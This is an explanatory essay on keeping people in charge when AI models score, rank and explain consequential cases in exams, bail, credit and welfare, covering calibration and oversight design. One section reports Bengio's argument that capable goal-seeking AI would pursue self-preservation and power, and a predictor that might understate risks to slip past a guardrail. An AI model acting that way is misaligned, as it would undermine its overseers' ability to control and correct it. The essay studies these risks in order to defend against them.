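# AI that scores and explains while people decide: human decision authority in consequential institutional decisions

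## What it means for a model to advise and a person to decide

Banks, hospitals, courts, exam boards and welfare offices use computer models to estimate things such as how likely a borrower is to default or whether a patient will get worse. Often a member of staff reads the estimate, looks at the rest of the file and decides. The practice is older than modern AI. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), Kentucky has used a formula to rate defendants before trial since 1976 and has left bail decisions to judges. Newer models take in video and free text as well as tick-box answers, and a language model can write out reasons alongside the number.

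In education, models flag suspected cheating and rank applicants, while staff decide the cases. In credit, a model predicts default and the lender may advise its employees to refuse applicants who score below a cut-off, but an employee often makes the final decision. In mental health care, clinicians weigh a predicted risk of self-harm when they decide whether to admit a patient. In justice, judges see a risk rating before they set bail, and some police officers see one before they choose between custody and rehabilitation. Welfare agencies use models to assess who qualifies for a benefit, insurers use them to assess risk in life and health cover, and employers use them to screen job applicants, sometimes with less human involvement than the employers think. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* reports that the UK's data protection regulator spoke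 with 30 employers in 2025 and early 2026 and concluded that many were probably letting software decide on its own.

### One case, from recording to appeal

Suppose a candidate takes an English exam at home to apply to a university, as people do with the Duolingo English Test. The exam software records video, keystrokes and the time spent on each question. Staff at the testing organisation chose months earlier what to record, so people have shaped the case before any model runs.

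A separate proctoring company runs the model, which takes the recording and produces a *score* of 0.82, an estimate of the probability that somebody helped the candidate. A score can also be a rank or a similarity value, such as how closely one essay resembles another. A similarity of 0.82 does not mean an 82 per cent probability. The proctoring company is the *score supplier*, the organisation that produces the score. The testing organisation is a *receiving institution*, one that gets a score or result produced elsewhere and must act on it. Many institutions run their own model and fill both roles.

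The testing organisation has set a threshold of 0.60. Sessions above it go to a person, and the software certifies the rest.

The screen shows a few lines of text beside the score, reporting that the candidate looked away 31 times and answered the hardest items faster than the easy ones, and that the microphone picked up a second voice at minute 47. This text is the *rationale*, the reasons or evidence shown with a score. A program may compute it from the model, or a language model may write it afterwards, and the two methods may give different accounts.

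The *reviewer* is the person who sees the score and rationale and settles the case. She plays minute 47, hears the voice, cannot make out the words, and cancels the result. She records the cancellation with her name, the time and the evidence she relied on, and the result stays on hold until she does. She has *decision authority* because she could also have certified the result despite the score of 0.82. Decision authority is the recognised power to settle a case, even against the score.

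The testing organisation then writes to tell the candidate what it decided and why, that a model flagged the session, and how to appeal. British data protection law already has similar requirements for outcomes that software produces by itself. *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*, by the law firm Freeths, says people must be able to "understand, challenge and seek review" of those outcomes. The candidate replies that a neighbour had the radio on. A second member of staff, who took no part in the first review, cleans up the audio, recognises a football commentary and restores the result.

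The university is a receiving institution too. It gets a valid certificate or none, and has no recording to play.

If the reviewer could not certify against the score, she would no longer be deciding, even if every other step stayed the same and her name was still on the form. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), gives a real example of people who were involved but lacked this kind of power. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS adds that operators who formally hold the power may still not use it, because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right.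 Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, describes what is required as "a genuine alternative to the AI system's output".

### Four arrangements, and the line that runs between them

"The model advises" can mean at least two things: that it predicts or that it recommends. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) makes this distinction. A prediction concerns what will happen, while a recommendation concerns what to do about it, so somebody has to judge which mistakes are worse before the software can issue a recommendation. Many recommendations can fit the same prediction. If a defendant has a one in ten chance of missing the court date, two legislatures may both understand that number correctly, yet one may advise release and the other bail.

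Two further arrangements give the software more than an advisory part. Here are all four, in the exam case:

| Arrangement | What happens in the exam case | If no person does anything |
|---|---|---|
| The model only informs | The reviewer sees 0.82 and the evidence | The result stays on hold |
| The model recommends an action | The screen also reads "cancel this result" | The result stays on hold |
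| The model acts unless a person stops it | The software cancels after 48 hours unless a reviewer objects | The cancellation takes effect |
| The model acts alone | The software cancels at once | The cancellation takes effect |

People in this field use the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" loosely. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two with a causal test and place this distinction at the centre of their taxonomy. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process can never produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default and the person can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

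On an influential scale of automation from 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. Level 6 is just one step higher in machine authority on the scale, but Baum and Laux think it gives the person a different kind of role. Suppose a system suggests cancelling some exam results and all the reviewers are ill for a week. If the reviewers have to approve each cancellation, the candidates wait until they return. If the reviewers only have a few days to veto, the results are cancelled without anyone having looked at them.

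The test is only about structure. Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine", so a reviewer who clicks "approve" on every file without opening any is fully in the loop. Approving the model's output without examining the case is usually called *rubber-stamping*. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared for the job and placed to monitor the process and step in, so as to reduce the risks substantially. On their account, a well-run switch can therefore protect people better than a perfunctory gate. That seems right, and it limits what an institution can claim on the grounds that a person signs every decision.

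Whether a person decides also depends on the process in question. In the exam case, every cancellation needs the reviewer's approval. But the software certifies sessions that score below 0.60 without her, including one that scored 0.55 in which the test-taker cheated successfully. An institution can therefore truthfully say that a person makes every adverse decision, even though software alone makes most of the decisions.

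Baum and Laux raise the separate question of where the reviewer's judgement comes from. A judge who gets a risk score but also knows the case and the law could in principle reach the same view without the score, whereas a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an AI overlay could not do without the overlay. The exam reviewer is in the judge's position as long as she can play the recording. If she has only the written rationale, she is closer to the surgeon's position, even though her place in the causal chain has not changed.

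Other writers use these terms differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) assigns them by level of risk and adds a third, "human-in-command". Its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a model's predictions about safety in a clinical trial. If the trial cannot proceed without that approval, Baum and Laux would call the researcher a human in the loop. A policy that requires "a human in the loop" is therefore rather vague unless it specifies what happens when the human does nothing.

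### When a score works as a recommendation

Institutions often defend the arrangement by saying that the model gives a score and a person makes the decision. Draft guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What is ADM?* (2026), makes the same distinction. It describes a hospital whose software sorts incoming patients by urgency. The predicted risk level is "profiling", and the hospital makes an automated decision when it triages patients on that basis without meaningful human involvement. The distinction is clear enough as a definition but less clear on a reviewer's screen, because a designer can steer the reviewer towards an action without using the word "recommend".

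Kentucky's 2011 formula added up points from twelve questions. Court staff labelled 0 to 5 points low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges saw the label but not the points, so a defendant with 13 points looked the same as one with 6 and quite different from one with 14. In June 2011 the state legislature recommended that judges set no money bail for low and moderate risk defendants. In the months before, about 90 per cent of cases had carried one of those two labels, yet judges had waived money bail in only 32 per cent of them.

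The formula did not change, so Albright could isolate the effect of the recommendation by comparing cases on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, before and after the law. Lenient decisions rose by around 40 per cent in cases just below the boundary. Since the law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, some of that rise might have come from judges who had previously ignored it. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the level in about 80 per cent of cases, and so put the effect of the recommendation itself at 30 to 40 per cent. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. This is a useful check because the "low risk" label gave judges no new information about them. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow official advice are blamed less when a released defendant reoffends.

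Before June 2011, a rating of "moderate" on a Kentucky file was information, but afterwards the same rating from the same formula was in effect advice to release. Whether a reviewer is getting information or advice therefore depends on the rules and expectations surrounding the score, and nobody can tell which it is from the score or the screen alone.

In 2017, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that labelled people as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports that they often followed the label. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for decisions that people formally make under this kind of influence. It advises institutions whose staff rely heavily on a system to treat that system as if it were automated.

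A sort order can have the same effect. If a fraud team has time for twenty files a day and the software lists two hundred by score, the ranking determines which 180 people nobody will investigate that day. A pre-filled form is cruder still, because a reviewer who finds "cancel" already ticked needs a reason only to change it. Even plain statistics can point to an answer. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes several displays built for intensive-care doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One showed the predicted risk under whichever treatment the doctor selected. Another showed what earlier clinicians had most often done in similar cases. Neither named a preferred plan, but the researchers acknowledge that a doctor could infer a recommendation from either.

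The wording of a model's advice can still affect what people decide. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 954 people, including 438 clinicians, read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Some participants saw advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against Black and Muslim men. When the advice read as an instruction to call the police, clinicians' odds of doing so were about one and a half times as high for those men as for others. When the same output appeared as a flag for "risk of violence", the disparity disappeared. The flag and the instruction implied the same action, because participants had been told to call the police only if they thought the person might turn violent.

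A later experiment on sepsis suggests that the softer format is not always the safer one. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases. The model's advice was often poor, and a doctor who always followed its single recommendation would have chosen well 31.8 per cent of the time. Doctors who saw that recommendation chose well in 56.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 42.9 per cent for those who saw only a list of options to avoid and 47.1 per cent for those without any advice. The two formats differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from no advice. Many doctors seem to have questioned the single recommendation and chosen a better treatment close to it. The two experiments differ in task and in the kind of error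 the model made, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Together they make it hard to maintain that any format informs people without influencing their decisions.

Leaving out the recommendation does not remove the value judgements. The philosophy paper *Owning Decisions* points out that purely descriptive systems can favour some goals over others. For example, whoever built the exam model chose to predict whether a candidate had outside help, but could have chosen to predict whether the candidate's English is good enough for the course.

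European regulators have begun to write this scepticism into rules. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as education, hiring, credit and justice, but exempts systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats software that scores or ranks material, or marks it "useful" or "less useful", as doing more than a narrow procedural task. Under the draft, software built to produce a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case "plays a decisive role in the assessment", and requiring a human to take part does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, so the wording may change. The EU's highest court had already held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA,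 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

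## Why the decision is kept from the model

If a credit score can amount to a decision, as in the SCHUFA case, an institution needs a good reason to insist that a person still decide each case. Institutions and their defenders give several reasons. A probability does not determine what to do. A person can answer for a decision in a way that a program cannot. The reviewer may have information that the model was not given, and a system that only estimates may be safer than one that also acts. People often treat these reasons as interchangeable, but they support different arrangements, and only some of them require the reviewer to be good at the job.

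### A probability does not settle what to do

The best-known dispute on this point was about scientists. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make ethical judgements as part of doing science, and not only when they choose what to study. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone who concludes that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should be much surer than someone who concludes that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

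Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of this argument but drew the opposite conclusion. If accepting a hypothesis requires judging how bad a mistake would be, then scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should report how probable each one is and leave the choice to whoever has to act. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The probability might be high enough for the monkey but not for the child. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe will then serve one of them badly. Applying the stricter standard to everyone would still give the vet the wrong answer.

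Jeffrey showed how the weighing works with a skater at a frozen lake. She thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If skating is as good as falling in is bad, the sum is 4 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 3, which is positive, so she should skate. If his example is changed so that falling in is ten times as bad as skating is good, the sum becomes 4 × 1 − 1 × 10 = −6, and she should stay on the bank, although her estimate of the ice is the same. An institution does a similar sum when it chooses the threshold at which it acts on a score. A testing organisation might cancel a certificate at 0.82, since the candidate can sit the exam again, while a university considering expelling a student would want to be surer.

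Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability *p* accepts another hypothesis, that the probability is *p*, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He admitted that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to apply, and looked nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving a degree of confirmation. He thought these difficulties might defeat his own position, but that they did not save Rudner's.

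Jeffrey seems right that one score can serve people with different things at stake, but Rudner was right that somebody has to accept the score first. The people who built the exam model chose the training cases, defined "outside help" and decided how much error they would tolerate before release. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly argues that when institutions turn need into a predicted cost and merit into a score, the system has begun to exercise authority before anyone makes a final decision. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Kentucky's bail labels show how much that form can matter, since judges could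 not examine the judgement behind the line between moderate and high risk.

Still, institutions often overstate this argument, which shows that people have to weigh the errors but not that they have to do so in every case. An exam board could decide once how much worse a wrongful cancellation is than a missed cheat, set the threshold to match and let software apply it. The board needs to judge individual cases only where the consequences vary in ways it could not write down beforehand, as when a candidate will lose a university place if the result is late. Barot gives justice as an example of a field where knowing the likelihoods is not enough, because decisions also depend on ethical concerns, social context and long-term consequences.

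How high the stakes seem also depends on who is weighing them. In Bonderud (2025), *AI decision-making*, an article for IBM, the consultant Guy Pearce describes AI lending decisions as relatively low-stakes, since at worst borrowers default and the company has to take legal action. That is the worst outcome for the lender, and it leaves out the applicant whom the model wrongly refuses.

### Somebody has to answer for the decision

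Bonderud begins with a rule from a 1979 IBM training manual: a computer "can never be held accountable", so it must never make a management decision. In the exam case, the candidate can ask the reviewer why she cancelled the result. Her manager or a court can question her, compare her answer with the recording and penalise her if she never played it. A language model can also give reasons, perhaps better written than hers, but nobody can fine or dismiss it, and it loses nothing if those reasons are false. The testing organisation can withdraw the model, and that may be very effective, but the people who chose it still have to explain themselves.

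The argument fails when the person who answers for a decision had little power over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. Elish argues that people may hold someone responsible for what a system did even though that person had only limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", in the words of EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

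Bonderud describes an April 2024 crash in which a Tesla in "full self-driving" mode killed a motorcyclist. Police arrested the driver, who admitted looking at a phone although the system required supervision. Bonderud notes that one could also blame Tesla, because its software failed to spot the motorcyclist, or the regulator, whose testing may not have been thorough enough. Pearce worries about the opposite mistake of spreading blame over a whole organisation, because in his view "shared accountability often leads to no accountability".

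An exam reviewer would be in a crumple zone if she had two minutes per file, no audio and a manager who questioned every departure from the score. Her name would be on the cancellation, though she would have had little choice. Barot suggests that reviewers may also be more willing to follow an algorithm when people hold the algorithm responsible for the outcome.

Blame should match the power each party had. A reviewer can fairly answer for a decision if she had the evidence, time and authority to decide otherwise. The testing organisation should answer for the model, the threshold and the reviewer's workload, because it chose all three. Candidates also need to learn why a reviewer cancelled their results, or even a conscientious reviewer is of limited use to them. Ji argues that work on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who operates the system, when the more important question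 is whether the person being judged can understand and challenge the judgement.

Ben Green raises a more serious objection, to the rules themselves. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he observes that many policies let governments use algorithms, despite a record of injustice, as long as a person has some control over the final decision. Legislators have not properly examined whether people can provide the protection these policies rely on. If people cannot, the policies reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their flaws.

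A welfare agency's fraud model might wrongly flag large numbers of single parents. If the agency had no reviewers, critics would demand proof that the model was fit to use. With reviewers, the agency can reply that a person checks every case and keep using the model. This objection to human review is hard to answer where reviewers rarely catch errors. Removing the reviewers would not solve the problem, since the same bad model would then run with no human check. But the agency should not be able to cite its reviewers as evidence that the model is good enough. It should have to show that the model works and, separately, that the reviewers catch a useful share of its mistakes.

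### What never reached the model

The exam candidate mentioned the neighbour's radio only on appeal, after the model had produced its score. Many people see such information as the most natural reason to leave the decision with a person. The reviewer only needs information that the model lacked, such as a doctor's letter or a conversation with the candidate. She does not have to be better than the model at reading the same evidence.

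This reason is also the most likely to weaken as models improve. Kentucky's formula used the answers to twelve questions, so a judge who had read the file was bound to have more information. A current model can process the recording, the doctor's letter and the appeal, and then produce a new score. The more an institution gives the model, the less information only the reviewer has. The reviewer will usually still have some, because people mention things in person that they would not write down, and because some facts come out only when somebody looks for them. An institution can find out how useful this information is by recording how often its reviewers rely on information the model did not have, and how often they turn out to be right.

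More information does not guarantee a better decision. Barot warns that human intervention can worsen results, and cites a psychiatry study in which clinicians made worse decisions than the system alone, whether or not they had seen its recommendations.

### Estimating without pursuing goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a different reason for separating estimates from actions, which gets stronger as models become more capable. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a very capable system with its own goals is likely to try to preserve itself and gain power, because both help with almost any goal. They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. One part generates theories to account for the data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help researchers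 and also act as a guardrail for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves. It would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action was to cause harm and block the action if the risk exceeded a limit people had agreed on.

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build this system. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how LawZero hopes to do this. It treats agency as a combination of intelligence, preferences about outcomes and the range of actions open to a system. LawZero wants its system to have a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

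LawZero's plan changes both the training data and the training process. The data would record who said what, so a web page claiming that the Earth is flat would teach the model only that somebody wrote this. The model would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. The training process would never reward the model for what happens after people act on its predictions, a property LawZero calls "consequence invariance".

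In one of their examples, a classifier trained simply to fit its observations has no goal, but one whose makers artificially give double weight to one class has a preference. This is close to Jeffrey's division of labour. The model should estimate the probability that a candidate cheated, and people should decide separately how much worse it is to punish an honest candidate than to miss a dishonest one.

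Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the proposal into a formal argument. They ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that could lead to serious harm even behind a guardrail. In simplified notation, they prove that, under their assumptions:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

The predictors that training might start from can be grouped by how well they meet the training objective, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. The researchers argue that *R* is tiny, because a predictor would have to understate risks in a coordinated way across many questions to cause the kind of harm they have in mind, and very few would do that by chance. *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. They expect *C* to be small too, because nothing in the training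 rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. They have proved the inequality, but the reassuring conclusion still depends on their reasons for thinking that both numbers are small.

The proof also does not cover several risks that would matter to a bank or a hospital: mistakes caused by too little data, people misusing an honest predictor, and the safety of agents that others build on it. Preparing the training data would require a method for separating facts from claims, and the paper specifies what that method must achieve but does not supply a finished one. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons".

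Institutions should not assume that the language models they can buy today work like this. A consistent predictor gives the same probability whether someone asks for it directly or calculates it from the predictor's other answers. Suppose a model puts the chance of outside help at 0.82. It also gives a 0.4 chance that the second voice came from a radio, a 0.1 chance of outside help if it did, and a 0.9 chance if it did not. Those answers imply that the chance of outside help is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58, not 0.82. *Latent Coherence* (2026) sets out to test frontier models for this kind of consistency. It cites earlier findings that language models break even simpler rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to one.

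The catastrophic part of Bengio's argument has little bearing on most lending or exam decisions, because a model that predicts loan defaults will not seize power. The idea of consequence invariance is more useful there. A score supplier that retrained its model to win reviewers' agreement would violate consequence invariance by rewarding the model for its effect on people instead of its accuracy. But that principle does not ensure that a person makes the decision, since a lender could connect a predictor with no goals to software that sends refusal letters.

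Keeping goals out of the model is therefore not enough to put a person in charge. Fornasiere and colleagues do give a reason for wanting a person in charge. They do not think human scientists should be as detached as their machine, and they call human partiality "a condition of responsibility". They are not yet sure that AI can handle that responsibility.

### Too many decisions to check

In 2026, financial officials began to question openly whether people could check everything that AI systems do. In May, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, thought retaining overall accountability was more important than having people check everything. In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that relying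 on a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. In the same speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she noted that the length of the software tasks that AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024.

That month the FSB (2026) also published 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that use AI. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reported that the limits of human review at scale had shaped the recommendations on oversight. The Bank of England (2026) heard similar doubts from banks and insurers at three roundtables in late 2025. Several participants wanted risk managers to focus more on testing and monitoring whole systems and on setting limits on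 their outcomes.

Firms have an interest in saying that people can't check every action, since reviewers cost money, but the arithmetic supports them. If a payments agent takes 100,000 actions a day and each check lasts one minute, a bank needs more than 200 people checking for eight hours without a break. It would probably end up paying for rubber-stamping. This objection is much weaker for an exam board with forty flagged sessions a week, or for a court that sets bail. The officials also don't seem to want decisions that nobody answers for. They would give more of the responsibility to the people who run the whole process, who could also have authority to stop it.

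### If the model is right more often than the reviewer

The case for giving the decision to the more accurate party gets stronger as models improve. Suppose an exam board collects 1,000 flagged sessions and later learns the truth about each. The model alone would have got 50 wrong. The reviewers, who saw the model's score and could overrule it, got 80 wrong. Keeping the reviewers produced 30 more mistakes, some of which may have denied honest candidates their certificates. Anyone who wants the reviewers to keep deciding owes these candidates a better explanation than "a person should decide".

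In that situation, the reviewers' extra information is no longer a general reason to let them decide. If the information was useful and they used it well, they should have removed errors rather than adding them. They may still do better than the model in some kinds of cases, such as those where a candidate has sent in new evidence. The board could find those cases, let reviewers decide them, and leave the rest to the model.

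People still have to weigh the errors, because a simple count treats all mistakes alike. If most of the model's 50 mistakes were wrongful cancellations and most of the reviewers' 80 were missed cheats, the board might reasonably prefer the reviewers. It could also keep the model and raise the threshold. People have to make that choice, but they can make it for all candidates at once. Bengio's reason for keeping goals out of powerful models also still applies, because it never depended on reviewers being accurate. It does not, however, require a reviewer on every file.

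Accountability also remains a reason to keep the decision with people, because a more accurate model is no easier to sanction. A named director who chose the model and set the threshold could answer for the result, with staff to hear appeals. Most customers would probably be satisfied with that for a blocked card payment. But a defendant facing jail might reasonably want a decision from someone who has listened to the case and can be required to justify the outcome, even if a model would be right slightly more often.

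## The score: what the number says and where the threshold comes from

A director accountable for a threshold needs to know what kind of number staff will compare with it. Suppliers use "score" for at least four kinds of number, any of which can appear on a screen as 0.82: a probability, a place in a ranking, a measure of similarity, and a figure that a language model writes when asked how confident it is.

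Only a probability supports a statement such as "about four in five of these candidates had help". A fraud team can use a rank to decide which file to open first, but the top file might have a 90 per cent or a 3 per cent chance of fraud. A band such as Kentucky's "moderate" is a coarse rank. A similarity value, such as one between two courses a university wants to match, means little until somebody checks how often pairs with that value turn out to be equivalent.

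Scores between 0 and 1 are especially easy to misread as probabilities. In *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026), language models rated research papers from 0 to 1 on ten aspects, including originality. A 0.7 for originality is a mark, like seven out of ten, not the probability of any event.

Models can calculate "confidence" differently. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) compares Laya and Jev, which both choose among options the user supplies. If each gives the better of two options a probability of 0.82, Laya reports a confidence of 0.82, but Jev reports 0.64 because its formula assigns zero to a pure guess. An institution that switched from Laya to Jev and kept a threshold of 0.70 would start rejecting answers it used to accept.

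### Checking a probability against what happened

A score is calibrated if, for every value *s*,

P(outcome present | score = *s*) = *s*

Of all the exam sessions that score 0.82, for example, 82 per cent should turn out to involve help. As Brom and Weigang point out, this is a fact about groups of cases. The reviewer cannot tell from it whether the candidate she is reviewing had help.

The usual check is a reliability table, which sorts past cases into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with what happened. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, provide a small one. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state that chance for each. They then let it try. After they removed 13 unsuitable problems, the results were:

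| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The *expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average gap between the third column and the fifth, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

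(42 × 0.477 + 19 × 0.568 + 17 × 0.548 + 8 × 0.450 + 1 × 0.900) / 87 = 0.513

The stated chances were therefore about 51 percentage points too high on average. The *Brier score* is the average of (*p* − *y*)² across all cases, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50 per cent" every time.

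The model's figures could still have helped a mathematician choose which problems to try first. When a problem it solved was compared with one it failed to solve, the solved problem had the higher stated chance about 71 per cent of the time. But the figures could not have helped predict how many problems the model would solve, since they implied about 54 and it solved nine.

Brom and Weigang note that the ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bands and tends to be too high when a band holds few cases. A low ECE also does not make a score useful. If a lender gave every applicant the average default rate as a score, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish between applicants. Comparing a model's Brier score with the Brier score from predicting the base rate for everyone can reveal this problem.

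### Repairing a miscalibrated score

If a model's scores are too high or too low in a regular way, a second, much simpler model can correct them. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve to past cases whose outcomes are known:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *b*))

The software chooses *a* and *b* so that the corrected probabilities fit the outcomes as well as possible.

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) used this method in an experimental system that helps staff review loan applications. Tiwari trained the model on Lending Club loans from 2007 to 2016 and tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. Because only about a fifth of borrowers default, Tiwari gave defaults extra weight in training, which tends to raise predicted probabilities. Platt scaling removed most of this distortion, reducing the ECE from 0.286 to 0.059 and the Brier score from 0.216 to 0.127.

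The correction left the borrowers' ranking unchanged, so the model was no better at telling good borrowers from bad. Tiwari also reports that giving every borrower the 2018 default rate of 15.75 per cent would have produced a Brier score of 0.133. The finished model, which used 18 pieces of information about each loan, improved on that score by only about 4 per cent.

*Isotonic regression* fits a step function that never decreases. It can follow an irregular pattern that an S-shaped curve would miss, but it gives every case on the same step the same probability, so an institution cannot set a threshold between them. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applied both methods to eleven small models on two tasks. Both repaired the calibration, but isotonic regression reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2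 to 5.3, and in the worst cases left only one.

A third method, temperature scaling, adjusts a single number that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. It can make calibration worse. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), it raised one language model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.144 because the model stated only a few different probabilities. Platt scaling lowered the ECE to 0.007.

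### Calibrated overall, wrong here

A repair reflects the cases it was fitted to. Lending Club's default rate was 19.7 per cent in the training years, 23.1 per cent in 2017 and 15.75 per cent in 2018. Some of CredWise's remaining error may come from the drop between 2017 and 2018.

Moving a threshold to a new place can make it even less reliable. Brom and Weigang used English requests to find a threshold above which Jev's answers would be right at least 95 per cent of the time. When they applied it to 51 other language and regional versions of the same task, the answers reached that accuracy in eight. Under one rule they tested, an institution checking a threshold locally would need at least 58 accepted answers, all of them correct, to support a claim of 95 per cent accuracy, and 298 to support 99 per cent. An exam board with forty flagged sessions a week would need several weeks to gather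 298, even if every flag were right.

A score can also be calibrated overall but wrong for a particular group. Suppose 1,000 exam sessions score 0.80 and 800 of them involved help. Of the 1,000 sessions, 900 took place in quiet homes, and 765 of those (85 per cent) involved help. The other 100 took place in shared homes, where the microphone often picks up other people, and only 35 of those involved help. The reliability table shows a perfect match at 0.80, but the score is far too high for candidates in shared homes. A stricter standard, *multicalibration*, requires the score to match the outcomes within each group. Somebody has to choose which groups to check, and a testing organisation that never recorded who lives in a shared home could not have found this error.

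The hardest failure to see is a score calibrated to the wrong outcome. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Its cost predictions appeared well calibrated for both Black and White patients, but at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients.

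Past decisions can also distort the recorded outcomes. A child welfare agency deciding whether to look into a report wants to know what will happen if it does nothing, but its records include outcomes for families it had already helped. A model trained on all the records will treat families who responded well to help as low risk, and may recommend leaving similar families alone. One remedy is to train only on cases where the agency did not step in, provided the records capture the reasons for its choice. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models would account for this problem when asked to write the prediction software. Without a hint, six earlier models never did so in the child welfare task, while five newer ones did in 23 per cent of their responses. With full instructions, the rate was 99 to 100 per cent.

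CredWise was trained only on loans that Lending Club had made, so its results do not show whether its probabilities would be accurate for applicants whom Lending Club turned down.

### When true cases are rare

A model's flags can also lose most of their value although the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model catches 90 per cent of true cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Here is what it does with 10,000 files at two different base rates:

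| | 2% true cases | 0.2% true cases |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 98 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are right | 65% | 15% |

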